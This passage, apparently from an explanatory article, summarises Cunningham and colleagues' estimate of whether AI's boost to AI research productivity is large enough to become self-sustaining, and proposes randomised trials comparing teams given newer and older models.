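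Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how much research productivity had actually risen per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is correct, research productivity rose by about 9% per point over that period. This is below the 15% threshold, so they conclude that the acceleration was probably not self-sustaining. They think the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out that the acceleration could become self-sustaining soon.

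The fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, productivity rose by only about 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that speeding up people's work produces a smaller increase in total research effort, because experiments also need computing power.

The 15% threshold is quite uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but that estimate covers only the first stage of training. They also cite an estimate of a tenfold annual gain for the whole process. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would be enough. But the threshold would be higher if research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year because companies run so many AI agents. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which measurements could change the answer.

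Companies could easily supply some of the missing figures, such as their spending on people, on experiments and on running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to productivity. A company could give some teams its latest model and others an older one, with the same computing power, and compare their progress on real projects. If it repeated the trial with each new model and divided the productivity gain by the difference in index points between the two models, it could see whether the feedback is getting stronger.
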